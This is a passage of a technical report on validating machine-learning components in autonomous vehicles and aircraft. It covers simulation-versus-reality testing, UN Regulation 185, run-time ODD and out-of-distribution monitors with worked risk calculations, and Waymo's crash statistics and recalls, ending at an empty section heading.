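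Small cars allow more runs for less money. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2022) compared a small physical car with its "digital twin", a simulated copy. They tested both with disturbed camera images and with images altered to mislead the driving network. The physical car had no instrument to measure how well it kept to its lane, so they estimated this from its camera images. Some kinds of test had the same outcome in simulation and on the physical car, and for some others the network's uncertainty in simulation helped predict the physical result. For the remaining kinds, the outcomes differed even though the digital twin was faithful, so engineers would still have to run those tests physically.

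### Experiments since 2025

A failure that appears in physical tests but not in simulation could come from the brakes, the camera or the way the two interact. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) separates these causes by testing a small car entirely in software, with a physical vehicle in the loop, in mixed reality, and entirely in the real world. In the mixed-reality tests, the car drives physically while its sensor data combine real surroundings with virtual objects. The researchers tested two designs, one with separate modules for perception and planning and one with a single network that turns sensor data into driving commands. They compared how the car moved, what it perceived and how it behaved.

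The software and vehicle-in-the-loop tests simplified important parts of real motion and sensing. Mixed reality made perception more realistic while keeping the tests safe and controlled. This suggests spending a limited budget on whichever part of the simulation causes the mismatch with reality, since a better tyre model will not help a network that fails because simulated walls look too clean. But all the driving took place indoors with a small car, so the study provides no evidence about rain, low sun or how heavy vehicles such as buses move.

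Programmers build a conventional simulator from shapes, materials and equations of motion. A learned world simulator is a neural network, trained on recordings, that generates the next camera images from the previous ones and the machine's actions. Google DeepMind tested one in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), using its video model Veo to simulate a two-armed robot. The team compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 physical trials of eight versions of the robot's control network on five tasks. The simulator correctly predicted which versions would do better, including with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, and which kinds of change would reduce performance most. The team also used it to search for unsafe behaviour.

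Predicting a ranking is easier than predicting a failure rate. If three control networks succeed in 90%, 80% and 60% of physical trials, a simulator that gives them 45%, 40% and 30% ranks them correctly, and its scores correlate perfectly with the physical success rates. These scores are enough for a developer choosing between versions, but a safety engineer who has to show a failure rate below 10^-3 would learn almost nothing from them.

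Learned simulators can also generate events that nobody has recorded on the road. In February 2026, Waymo presented one built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It produces camera and lidar data and can show a car meeting a tornado or an elephant. Such a scene may reveal a weakness worth fixing, but testers cannot compare it with a physical run, so a pass is weak evidence of what the car would do. The simulator and the driving network are also both trained on recordings. If those recordings include no overturned lorry seen from below, the simulator may draw one that looks like the lorries the network already recognises.

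### Correcting many simulated tests with a few physical ones

Even an inaccurate simulator can reduce the number of physical tests if the team measures its error. Let R be 1 when a physical run fails and 0 when it passes, and let S be the same for the simulated run. The team runs n scenarios both ways and a much larger number N only in simulation. It then estimates the physical failure rate as

(average R over the n pairs) − w × (average S over the n pairs − average S over the N simulations)

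where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose that in 500 pairs, 1.0% of the physical runs and 1.6% of the simulated runs fail, while 1.8% of all the simulations fail. The 500 pairs were slightly easier than average, so the estimate should rise. With w = 0.5, it becomes 1.0% − 0.5 × (1.6% − 1.8%) = 1.1%.

If r is the correlation between R and S and simulations are plentiful, the best choice of w multiplies the number of physical runs needed for a given precision by 1 − r². For the invented simulator in the table, with 10 unsafe scenarios in 10,000, r is about 0.6. The reduction is therefore only just over a third, even though the simulator catches 80% of failures. With w = 1, the team would need more physical runs than if it ignored the simulator, because the simulation and the physical test disagree on 12 scenarios and only 10 fail physically.

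*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to driving and four-legged robots. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method for robot arms and reports saving 20% to 25% of the physical trials, roughly what the formula gives for a correlation of 0.45 to 0.5. These methods need physical tests that represent the conditions in real use, so selecting scenarios because the simulator flagged them would bias the result.

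### How engineers validate a simulator

Engineers usually validate a simulator's parts before the whole. For the shuttle, they might compare simulated and measured braking distances, then simulated and real detector outputs for the same street, and finally entire encounters. They should set the tolerance for each comparison beforehand and reserve some measurements for these comparisons rather than using them to tune the model.

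Checking a simulation only on complete encounters can hide errors that cancel out. If the simulated detector reports pedestrians half a second early and the simulated brakes are too weak, the simulated shuttle may still stop where the real one does at 30 km/h, but at 20 or 40 km/h the two errors no longer cancel out.

Comparing a network's outputs on real and simulated images of the same scene is more useful than checking whether the simulated images look right to a person. The network may react to faint noise or to the sharpness of an edge, which an engineer comparing two pictures would overlook. The comparison needs to be repeated after the network is retrained.

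The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, bases a simulator's credibility on five properties: what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the ODD and the assessment. Under the last criterion, a developer cannot validate a simulator on dry motorways and then use it to get a bus approved for wet city streets.

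Comparing a simulator with physical tests gives evidence only about the conditions compared. Suppose the shuttle team measures braking on a dry road at 20, 30 and 40 km/h, and the simulator predicts every distance correctly. At 40 km/h with a friction coefficient of 0.8, the shuttle stops in 7.9 metres of hard braking. On a wet road with a coefficient of 0.5, it needs 12.6 metres. A simulator that still used the dry value would underestimate the distance by 4.7 metres, although it had passed every comparison. The shuttle's operational design domain (ODD) allows this speed on a wet road after the rain stops, because its speed limit depends on falling rain and not on the water left on the road.

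A team that compares a simulator with physical tests under selected conditions has to assume that the simulator's error changes smoothly between those conditions. This is reasonable for braking at an intermediate speed, such as 35 km/h, but harder to defend for a neural network's response to images. A validation plan therefore needs its own list of conditions for comparing the simulator with physical tests, and gaps in that list limit the conclusions that simulated tests can support.

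When physical tests are too expensive, testers sometimes compare simulators with each other. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2021), Borg and colleagues ran the same scenarios for a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators and found notable differences in the safety violations and in how the cars and pedestrians moved. In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), Biagiola and colleagues reported a failure only when two simulators agreed on it, which predicted the failures of a small car's digital twin better than either simulator did alone. When simulators disagree, at least one is wrong, but they may also agree because both leave out the same real-world condition, such as a puddle. The digital twin in the 2023 study was also a simulation.

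### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026) compares the two texts that make up the rules, which share a technical core. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, which also recognise each other's approvals. The European Union, Japan and South Korea belong to the agreement behind it. Global technical regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group, including the United States, China and Canada, where each country decides whether to put it into national law.

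Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The earliest date is therefore the end of January 2027, which is later than UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* suggests with its "roughly one month".

Both texts cover systems that do all the driving within an ODD, including those that hand control back to a person when the ODD ends. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* defines an ODD as belonging to a "feature", so a car that can drive itself on motorways and also park itself would need an ODD for each.

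The manufacturer must describe how it selects scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable situations, including those that require a fallback. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the main provisions. Under paragraph 7.3.2.16, test plans must explain how the chosen scenarios give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind that judgement. The scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations that call for prompt action, and failures of the system's own equipment. Under an annex, manufacturers can measure coverage by the scenarios they put in and by the driving skills the vehicle demonstrated.

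The rules require tests on real roads, and none of the paragraphs Foretellix quotes excludes miles driven as evidence. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, nevertheless concludes that miles driven no longer count. The quoted provisions also do not set a figure for "reasonable". The 20-test plan for the driver-monitoring camera covered 100% of the pairs of values but only 3.7% of the full combinations. A manufacturer could present either number with a method and a target, and the approval authority would have to decide whether the choice was sensible.

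Assessors must also check that simulation, track and road tests together cover enough to support the manufacturer's claims. Total coverage alone can mislead them, because a simulator can run every scenario on a list and bring the total to 100%, however many of those scenarios are also tested on a track. The requirement that simulators be credible is therefore very important. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft global text requires manufacturers to understand a simulator's limitations well enough for others to rely on its results. Authorities judge whether each test environment is suitable, and may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

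All this evidence goes into a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Inside Global Tech describes the benchmark as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system covering the whole life of the product. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, record safety-relevant data and report serious events to the authorities. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these duties than on fixed tests with pass marks. This suits systems with very different ODDs, since no single set of track tests would fit both a motorway lorry and a hospital shuttle. It also means two authorities could reach different conclusions from similar evidence.

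Some details are unsettled. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a guidance document dated 13 November 2026 explains how to provide the evidence, and regulators plan further work on credibility and testing. A British paper from September found requirements in No. 185 without matching assessment provisions, and the reverse. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that Britain has raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the car. A supplier could then avoid repeating the whole assessment for each car model, much like the supplier of a safety element out of context, but the proposal still includes validation in actual vehicles.

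Japan wants regulators to consider whether systems that use one AI model for the whole driving task need their own requirements, because their decisions are hard to inspect and their behaviour is hard to reproduce. These systems are also harder to test in simulation. A tester can give a separate planning module a simple list, such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead, walking left", but a single network that turns camera images into steering needs a realistic image for every moment of the test. Errors in the simulated light or road surface can therefore affect every result.

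## Detecting at run time that conditions have left the list

Proofs, random samples and simulated runs support claims only about inputs inside D. Nobody can keep the rain on the shuttle's route below the listed 7.6 millimetres an hour, so the shuttle has to measure the rain and respond safely when it exceeds that limit. An ODD exit is the moment when conditions stop meeting the ODD, and a run-time monitor is a separate check for problems during operation.

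### Three kinds of monitor

Safety engineers and machine-learning researchers developed such monitors largely independently, and their terms overlap. Dario and colleagues sort the monitors by what they detect.

An ODD monitor compares measurements with the listed limits. It often uses sensors the network doesn't use, such as satellite navigation, and its rules are usually simple enough for engineers to verify.

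An out-of-distribution monitor compares each input with the training data and rejects inputs that differ too much. Dario and colleagues reserve the term for monitors that examine only the input. Many published "out-of-distribution" detectors examine the network's internal values instead, so their alarms don't show whether the input was unusual or the network processed an ordinary one incorrectly.

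Dario and colleagues call this last type an out-of-model-scope monitor. It checks the network's internal values or output for signs that this particular network is making a mistake. Engineers should therefore judge it by how many of the network's wrong answers it catches, whether or not the inputs were unusual.

Some problems with the runway camera can be detected by only one of three monitors, which check the aircraft's position, the image and the network's internal values. An unusually large runway seen from 6.7 kilometres, outside the ODD, looks like an ordinary one seen from within it, so only the position monitor can detect the problem. If oil smears the lens while the aircraft is within its position limits, the network's internal values may look ordinary even when its answer is wrong, but the image monitor can detect that the image has far fewer sharp edges than the training images.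 On a clear day with a clean lens, the network might still mistake a taxiway for the runway. Because the conditions and the image are both normal, only the network's internal values might reveal the error.

Real failures can be harder to classify. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a rare traffic sign. A network may fail to learn the sign because few training images show it, which is a gap in the data. It may also fail because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score, which a rare sign hardly affects, and this is a fault in the model. Both failures look the same on the road.

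### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on the runway task, using synthetic landing images from the public LARD dataset. Their ODD is mainly a cone in front of the runway. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres), on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and at most 4 degrees to either side, with limits on its tilt as well. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images met these limits, and the team discarded the rest. They trained a small detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and kept 1,458 images of five others for validation. The test set contained 2,212 images of 79 further runways, some taken from outside the cone.

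The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's recorded position and tilt against the cone. The ODD also required clear daylight and good weather, but the dataset has no weather records, so the monitor could not check these conditions.

The out-of-distribution monitor calculated each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are. It rejected an image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images, for example in the outermost 1%.

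For the model-error monitor, the team recorded values from the network's last layer whenever the network detected a training runway correctly. The team then grouped these values and drew a box around each group, with a minimum and a maximum in every dimension. The monitor rejected any detection whose values lay outside all the boxes.

An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place. The test was strict, requiring the predicted and true outlines to share at least 70% of the area they covered together. The network failed it on 20.2% of the images. The first three columns of figures below are shares of all test images, and the last is calculated from them.

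| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model-error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and out-of-distribution | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and model-error | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
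| Out-of-distribution and model-error | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors. They overlapped only partly, since the errors each one caught add up to 12.7% of the images, while together they caught errors in 9.7%. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the three kinds of monitor complement each other.

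The last column is less encouraging. With all three monitors running, the system discarded 41% of its images, yet the error rate among the rest fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Any monitor that rejects many images will catch some errors by luck. The ODD monitor rejected 20.5% of the images and caught errors on 4.6% of all images, but rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on 4.1%. The out-of-distribution monitor also barely beat chance. The model-error monitor clearly beat it, since the model was wrong on 38% of the images that monitor rejected.

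An ODD monitor can be worth having even if it catches few errors, because it is meant to stop the system from relying on the network in conditions where nobody has verified it. This network apparently often worked just outside the cone, so engineers could not claim from these results that staying inside the cone made it much more accurate.

The out-of-distribution monitor did far better on damaged images. The team altered the test images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The out-of-distribution monitor caught all of these errors, but only by rejecting every image. The model-error monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of the images. The out-of-distribution monitor also rejected nearly every image under the weakest noise, when the network was still right 68% of the time. Under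 one medium-strength blur, the out-of-distribution and model-error monitors together missed errors on 27.5% of the images. The ODD monitor could not detect any of the damage, including the fog that the written ODD forbids, because the aircraft's recorded position was unchanged.

Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

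### People below an air taxi

An air taxi should abort its landing if somebody is standing on the landing pad. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes the German Aerospace Center's tests of a monitored person detector for this purpose, using a six-rotor drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins in place of people. The detector's ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres a second, camera angles within 10 degrees of straight down, and part of one airfield. The drone was allowed to fly higher and faster. In six of the twelve flights, the testers deliberately broke the detector's limits, for instance by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees.

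The flights produced 6,993 images, and the team labelled 587 of them, chosen at random.

| Images | Share of people found | Share of detections that were right |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled images | 51% | 74% |
| Those within the ODD | 87% | 96% |

Unlike the runway cone, these limits separated the conditions in which the detector worked well from those in which it did not. The size of the gain depends on how much flying takes place outside the limits, which was a lot in this test and would presumably be much less in a taxi service. Even inside the ODD, the detector missed 13% of people. The team suggests that an aircraft could hover for a few seconds and check for people several times, which helps if the misses are random but not if a person's clothing matches the concrete.

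On the last flight, three layers of transparent tape covered the lens. Height, speed and angle were within limits, and the brightness, saturation and entropy of the images hardly changed. The amount of edges, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed at or below 0.01 with the tape and at or above 0.1 on the flights within the ODD without tape. Any threshold between these values would have detected the tape without a false alarm. But this was only one fault over one airfield, and fresh snow might also leave an image with few edges.

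The monitor showed its results to an operator and was not connected to the autopilot. The flights therefore tested detection but not how an air taxi would respond to it.

### Easy checks and hard ones

To detect whether the driver-monitoring camera has left its 9-to-16-volt range, the car only has to measure the voltage and compare it with the two limits. It can check the number of displays and the camera's model once, at start-up, by reading its own configuration. Engineers can test both checks with ordinary methods, although the configuration check would miss a tablet that the owner later props on the dashboard.

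Other checks that look equally easy depend on additional data or assumptions being correct. The air-taxi detector's height limit applies to height above the ground, but satellite navigation gave Torens and colleagues height above an idealised model of the Earth's surface. They had to subtract the ground level shown on a terrain map, so an error in the map would shift the limit. A rain gauge on the shuttle measures rain only at the shuttle's location, and the rain at the next junction may be different.

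It is much harder to tell whether the road ahead is flooded. A few millimetres of water and half a metre of it can look alike from above, and no simple rule about pixels separates them. Another neural network could be trained on pictures of flooded and merely wet roads, but Christensen and colleagues left learned detectors out of their comparison because each would bring its own training and assurance problem and "would itself require another ODD". For example, a flood detector trained only on daylight pictures would need its own monitor to detect nightfall. A light meter can do that, and the chain of monitors can end there because engineers can verify the meter without another network. If the flood detector also needs a monitor for misleading reflections, no such simple instrument can end the chain.

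In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could recognise ODD conditions without special training. Engineers could then add a condition by editing the instructions. The team collected 2,320 photographs of 232 conditions, including worn road markings and hail. Given a plain list of conditions, GPT-4o recognised the main one in 40% of the photographs. Dividing the list among five "experts" with step-by-step instructions raised this to 73%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well. Ünal and colleagues consider this too low for a moving vehicle but useful for checking a route in advance. Newer models would probably score higher. However, the photographs were clear and mostly taken by day, and the best method needed about 24,000 tokens of instructions per photograph, which would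 be slow and expensive in a car.

A monitor can also report a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) feed measured light, rain, fog and speed into a probability model that estimates how much to trust a self-parking car's obstacle detector. They also use simulated drives to refine the ODD's limits automatically. One resulting rule puts speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, but another puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it when there is little rain. In otherwise identical conditions, a car at 60 km/h in light rain fits both rules. An engineer has to find and resolve such conflicts before a monitor uses the rules.

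### How much a monitor reduces the risk

A monitor splits the second term of the basic risk formula, which covers time outside D. If m is the share of the time outside D that the monitor misses, then

P(failure) = P(in D) × P(failure | in D) + P(outside D) × [m × P(failure | outside D) + (1 − m) × P(failure | fallback)]

In the invented example, the system spent 0.1% of its time outside D and failed there 10^-2 times an hour, which brought the total to 1.1 × 10^-5 failures an hour. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of ODD exits and the fallback never fails. The total becomes

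10^-6 + 0.001 × 0.1 × 10^-2 = 2 × 10^-6

or less than a fifth of what it was. Better performance inside D now matters more too. Cutting the failure rate there a hundredfold lowered the original total by only 9%, but it would halve this one.

The calculation assumes that missed exits are no more dangerous than detected ones, that the monitor reacts at once, that the fallback is safe and that there are no false alarms. The table drops one assumption at a time. In the slow-monitor case, each exit lasts 36 seconds.

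| Monitor and fallback | Failures per hour |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 1.1 × 10^-5 |
| Catches 90%, with every assumption met | 2.0 × 10^-6 |
| The missed 10% of exits carry half the danger | 6.0 × 10^-6 |
| The monitor takes 9 seconds to react | 4.3 × 10^-6 |
| The system fails 10^-3 times an hour during fallback | 2.9 × 10^-6 |
| One false alarm every ten hours, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure | 1.2 × 10^-5 |

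The case in the third row is a realistic worry, because a monitor is likely to detect heavy fog but miss thin fog that still hides a pedestrian. In the last row, the system would be safer without the monitor.

An ODD monitor does not help with conditions missing from the list, such as the street covered in fallen blossom.

### Fallback after an ODD exit

Detecting an exit helps little if the system then responds wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a notice that Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. In the formula, this exit is in the share the monitor catches, but the failure rate during fallback was far from zero.

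The same day, Waymo barred its cars from faster roads at times and places where flooding was more likely, using weather-related controls and changes to its maps. Weather and location are easier to check than the depth of a puddle, but the restriction also keeps cars off roads that turn out to be dry. It does not help when conditions leave the list in a way that no forecast predicts and the car fails to notice, as with the freeway construction zones in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

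Which fallback is safe depends on where the system is. The hospital shuttle can usually stop. A car that stops on a motorway in fog may be hit from behind, and an aircraft cannot stop. Torens and colleagues suggest that an air taxi could fly to another landing site, ask a pilot for help, or hover and look again. These options can run out, especially if many air taxis divert at once.

The system also needs a rule for when to resume. If the rain hovered around 7.6 millimetres an hour, a shuttle that used the same limit for stopping and resuming would stop and start every few minutes. Its makers could let it resume only after the rain has stayed below 6 millimetres an hour for five minutes. Torens and colleagues raise the stricter possibility that the learned component stays off after it first leaves its ODD. That would be simple to justify, but a component that often meets conditions outside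 its ODD would rarely be available.

### Warning time and false alarms

A person who serves as the fallback needs time to take over. Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD relies on cameras alone, and since 2021 Tesla has used software meant to detect degraded camera visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine.

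The investigation continues. In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla how long each step takes, from the obscured area coming into view, through recognition and the alert, to the system disengaging. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

The car must recognise the danger, alert the driver and hand over control before it reaches the danger. Suppose a car travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, detects a fog bank 240 metres ahead, which it will reach in 8 seconds. If recognition takes 3 seconds and the alert takes 1, the driver has 4 seconds left. A driver who needs 7 seconds to take over will be too late unless the car starts braking once it has given the alert. To provide those 7 seconds, it would have to decelerate at about 3.7 m/s² and enter the fog at about 15 km/h, which could surprise the traffic behind.

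Some conditions change slowly enough for an earlier warning. If the rainfall rate rises by at most 0.5 millimetres an hour each minute and the shuttle needs four minutes to reach its next stop, it should head there once the rate reaches 5.6 millimetres an hour, so that it arrives before the rain exceeds the limit of 7.6. Christensen and colleagues propose graded warning zones based on their affinity score, which falls gradually as conditions move away from the recorded ones. But earlier warnings also cause more unnecessary stops, because most showers that reach 5.6 millimetres an hour may never reach 7.6.

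False alarms can outnumber real ones even if the monitor is seldom wrong. Suppose the alarm sounds 90% of the time the system is outside D and 1% of the time it is inside. If the system spends 999 hours inside D and one hour outside, the alarm sounds falsely for about 10 hours and correctly for 54 minutes. The alarm is therefore false about eleven-twelfths of the time it sounds, and a driver may well learn to ignore it. If the vehicle responds automatically instead, each false alarm triggers an unnecessary fallback, which Ünal and colleagues point out is itself a hazard in dense traffic.

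Engineers can suppress brief false alarms by having the monitor alert the driver only after an alarm condition has lasted for, say, three seconds. In the fog example, this delay would leave the driver one second to take over instead of four.

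## Fleet records, recalls and accident reports

Once deployed, a system also encounters conditions that nobody listed or thought to monitor. Fleet-wide totals show how often it fails in service, and reports on single events can show why.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets, meaning all roads except freeways. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and percentages. The intervals include random variation in Waymo's crash counts but treat the human rate as exact.

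| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and annual mileage in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use. It weights each district by the district's share of Waymo's miles, because dense districts have more crashes. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A police-reported crash in the United States involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing crashes by the mileage of all vehicles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

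The last adjustment allows for the 32% of injury crashes that, by NHTSA's estimate, are not reported to police. This figure is open to question because it is a national estimate and under-reporting may differ between cities. Without the adjustment, the human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's reduction from 82% to 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the adjustment. The method comes from peer-reviewed work, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles.

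Waymo produces the comparison itself, so evidence from other sources is valuable. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026). Insurance claims do not depend on what the police record. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. The reductions were almost as large when Waymo's cars were compared with recent models that have modern driver assistance. The insurer Swiss Re led that study in collaboration with Waymo, so it is only partly independent.

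A driverless car may also have nobody inside to be hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes in federal records involved an empty car. Among the crashes Jang compared, somebody was injured in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human-driven ones. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag have fallen about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of the reduction in the injury rate, though they probably explain some of it.

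The fleet's record on deaths is still inconclusive. The failure-free formula requires 275 million miles without a death, and the fleet's total mileage is just short of that. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers the mileage too small.

### What an average says about a new city or a rare condition

The results vary a good deal between cities. The rates below are injury crashes per million miles.

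| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

In the other four areas, Waymo's injury rate was 85.4% below the human rate. Applying that reduction to the human rate in Los Angeles, 2.49 crashes per million miles, would have given a forecast of about 0.36 for Waymo. The actual rate was 0.86, more than twice as high. Waymo's cars were still much safer than human drivers in Los Angeles, but by a smaller margin than in the other areas.

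Small totals can also make a result look more certain than it is. Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, a 100% reduction compared with human drivers. At the human rate, they would have been expected to have only 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time by chance.

Insurers have long had to set prices with little local data, and their usual method is credibility weighting. The estimate for a new city is

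Z × (rate observed there) + (1 − Z) × (rate elsewhere), with Z = m / (m + k)

where m is the mileage in the new city and k is larger when cities resemble each other. With an invented k of 10 million miles, the first 2.5 million miles in a city get a weight of 0.2. If those miles in Los Angeles had shown 0.86 crashes per million, against 0.61 in the other four areas, the estimate would have been 0.66. After 67.1 million miles, it would be 0.83. The method assumes that the new city is the same sort of place as the old ones. None of the five areas has much snow, as Waymo acknowledges, so no choice of k turns these figures into an estimate for a northern city in January.

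A good average can also hide a condition that the system cannot handle at all. If a situation occurred once in 5 million miles and injured somebody every time, it would have caused about 54 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, and the overall reduction would still be 82%. An engineer would have to read the individual crash reports to find it. A dangerous mistake that did not cause a collision would not appear in the crash rate.

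### Sorting individual failures

After a failure, the right fix depends on how the list treated the condition involved. If the condition was missing, engineers need to extend the list. If it was listed but handled badly, they need to improve the system or narrow the domain. If it was excluded but the system ran anyway, they need a way to enforce the exclusion. The table gives the best-supported explanation for each case in the rest of this section. Waymo does not publish its full ODD, so for its cars "permitted" means only that they were allowed to drive there.

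| Case | Best-supported explanation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, flooded roads | Permitted, handled badly | The car detected the water and drove on |
| Waymo, freeway construction | Permitted road, closure handled badly | Cars passed closure signs and drove between cones |
| Waymo, police hand signals | Permitted, handled badly | The car obeyed the signal but did not stay stopped |
| Tesla Autopilot, roads with cross traffic | Excluded, used anyway | The manual limited the system to other roads |
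| Google, eye screening in Thailand | Missing from the main accuracy test | That test used only images clear enough to grade |

### Waymo's recalls over floods and construction zones

In the United States, a "recall" of a driverless car often means a software update. ABC13 Houston first reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) that nearly 4,000 cars were coming off the road, then corrected the article after Waymo explained that they were not.

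Recall 26E026, over flooded roads, covered 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's recall report describes the restrictions Waymo imposed after the flood of 20 April as a change to the "approved scope of operation". In effect, the company narrowed its ODD on the day of the incident, four days before its safety board decided on a recall. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

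Freeway construction zones were harder to handle. The table lists the dates from NHTSA's report on recall 26E035, which covered 3,871 vehicles, along with later events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones; Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved its handling of closures |
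| 18 May | Seven cars near San Francisco drive between cones into lanes under construction; Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars the cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

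For the May incidents, Waymo gave two possible causes: the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or it failed to recognise the construction zone. The two need different repairs. If a car recognises the cones but drives between them to avoid something else, the fault is in planning, and training on more pictures of cones will not fix it. The June software addressed both causes and also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and gave remote staff more scope to help a car that had entered one.

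The incidents also came in clusters, with seven on one day in May. Every car runs much the same software, so when one misreads a row of cones, those behind it are likely to do the same. Thirteen incidents on three days are therefore much weaker evidence of how often the fault occurs than thirteen unrelated ones would be. Likewise, a hundred cars passing one closure correctly is little evidence that the fleet will handle the next one.

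### California withdraws the freeways

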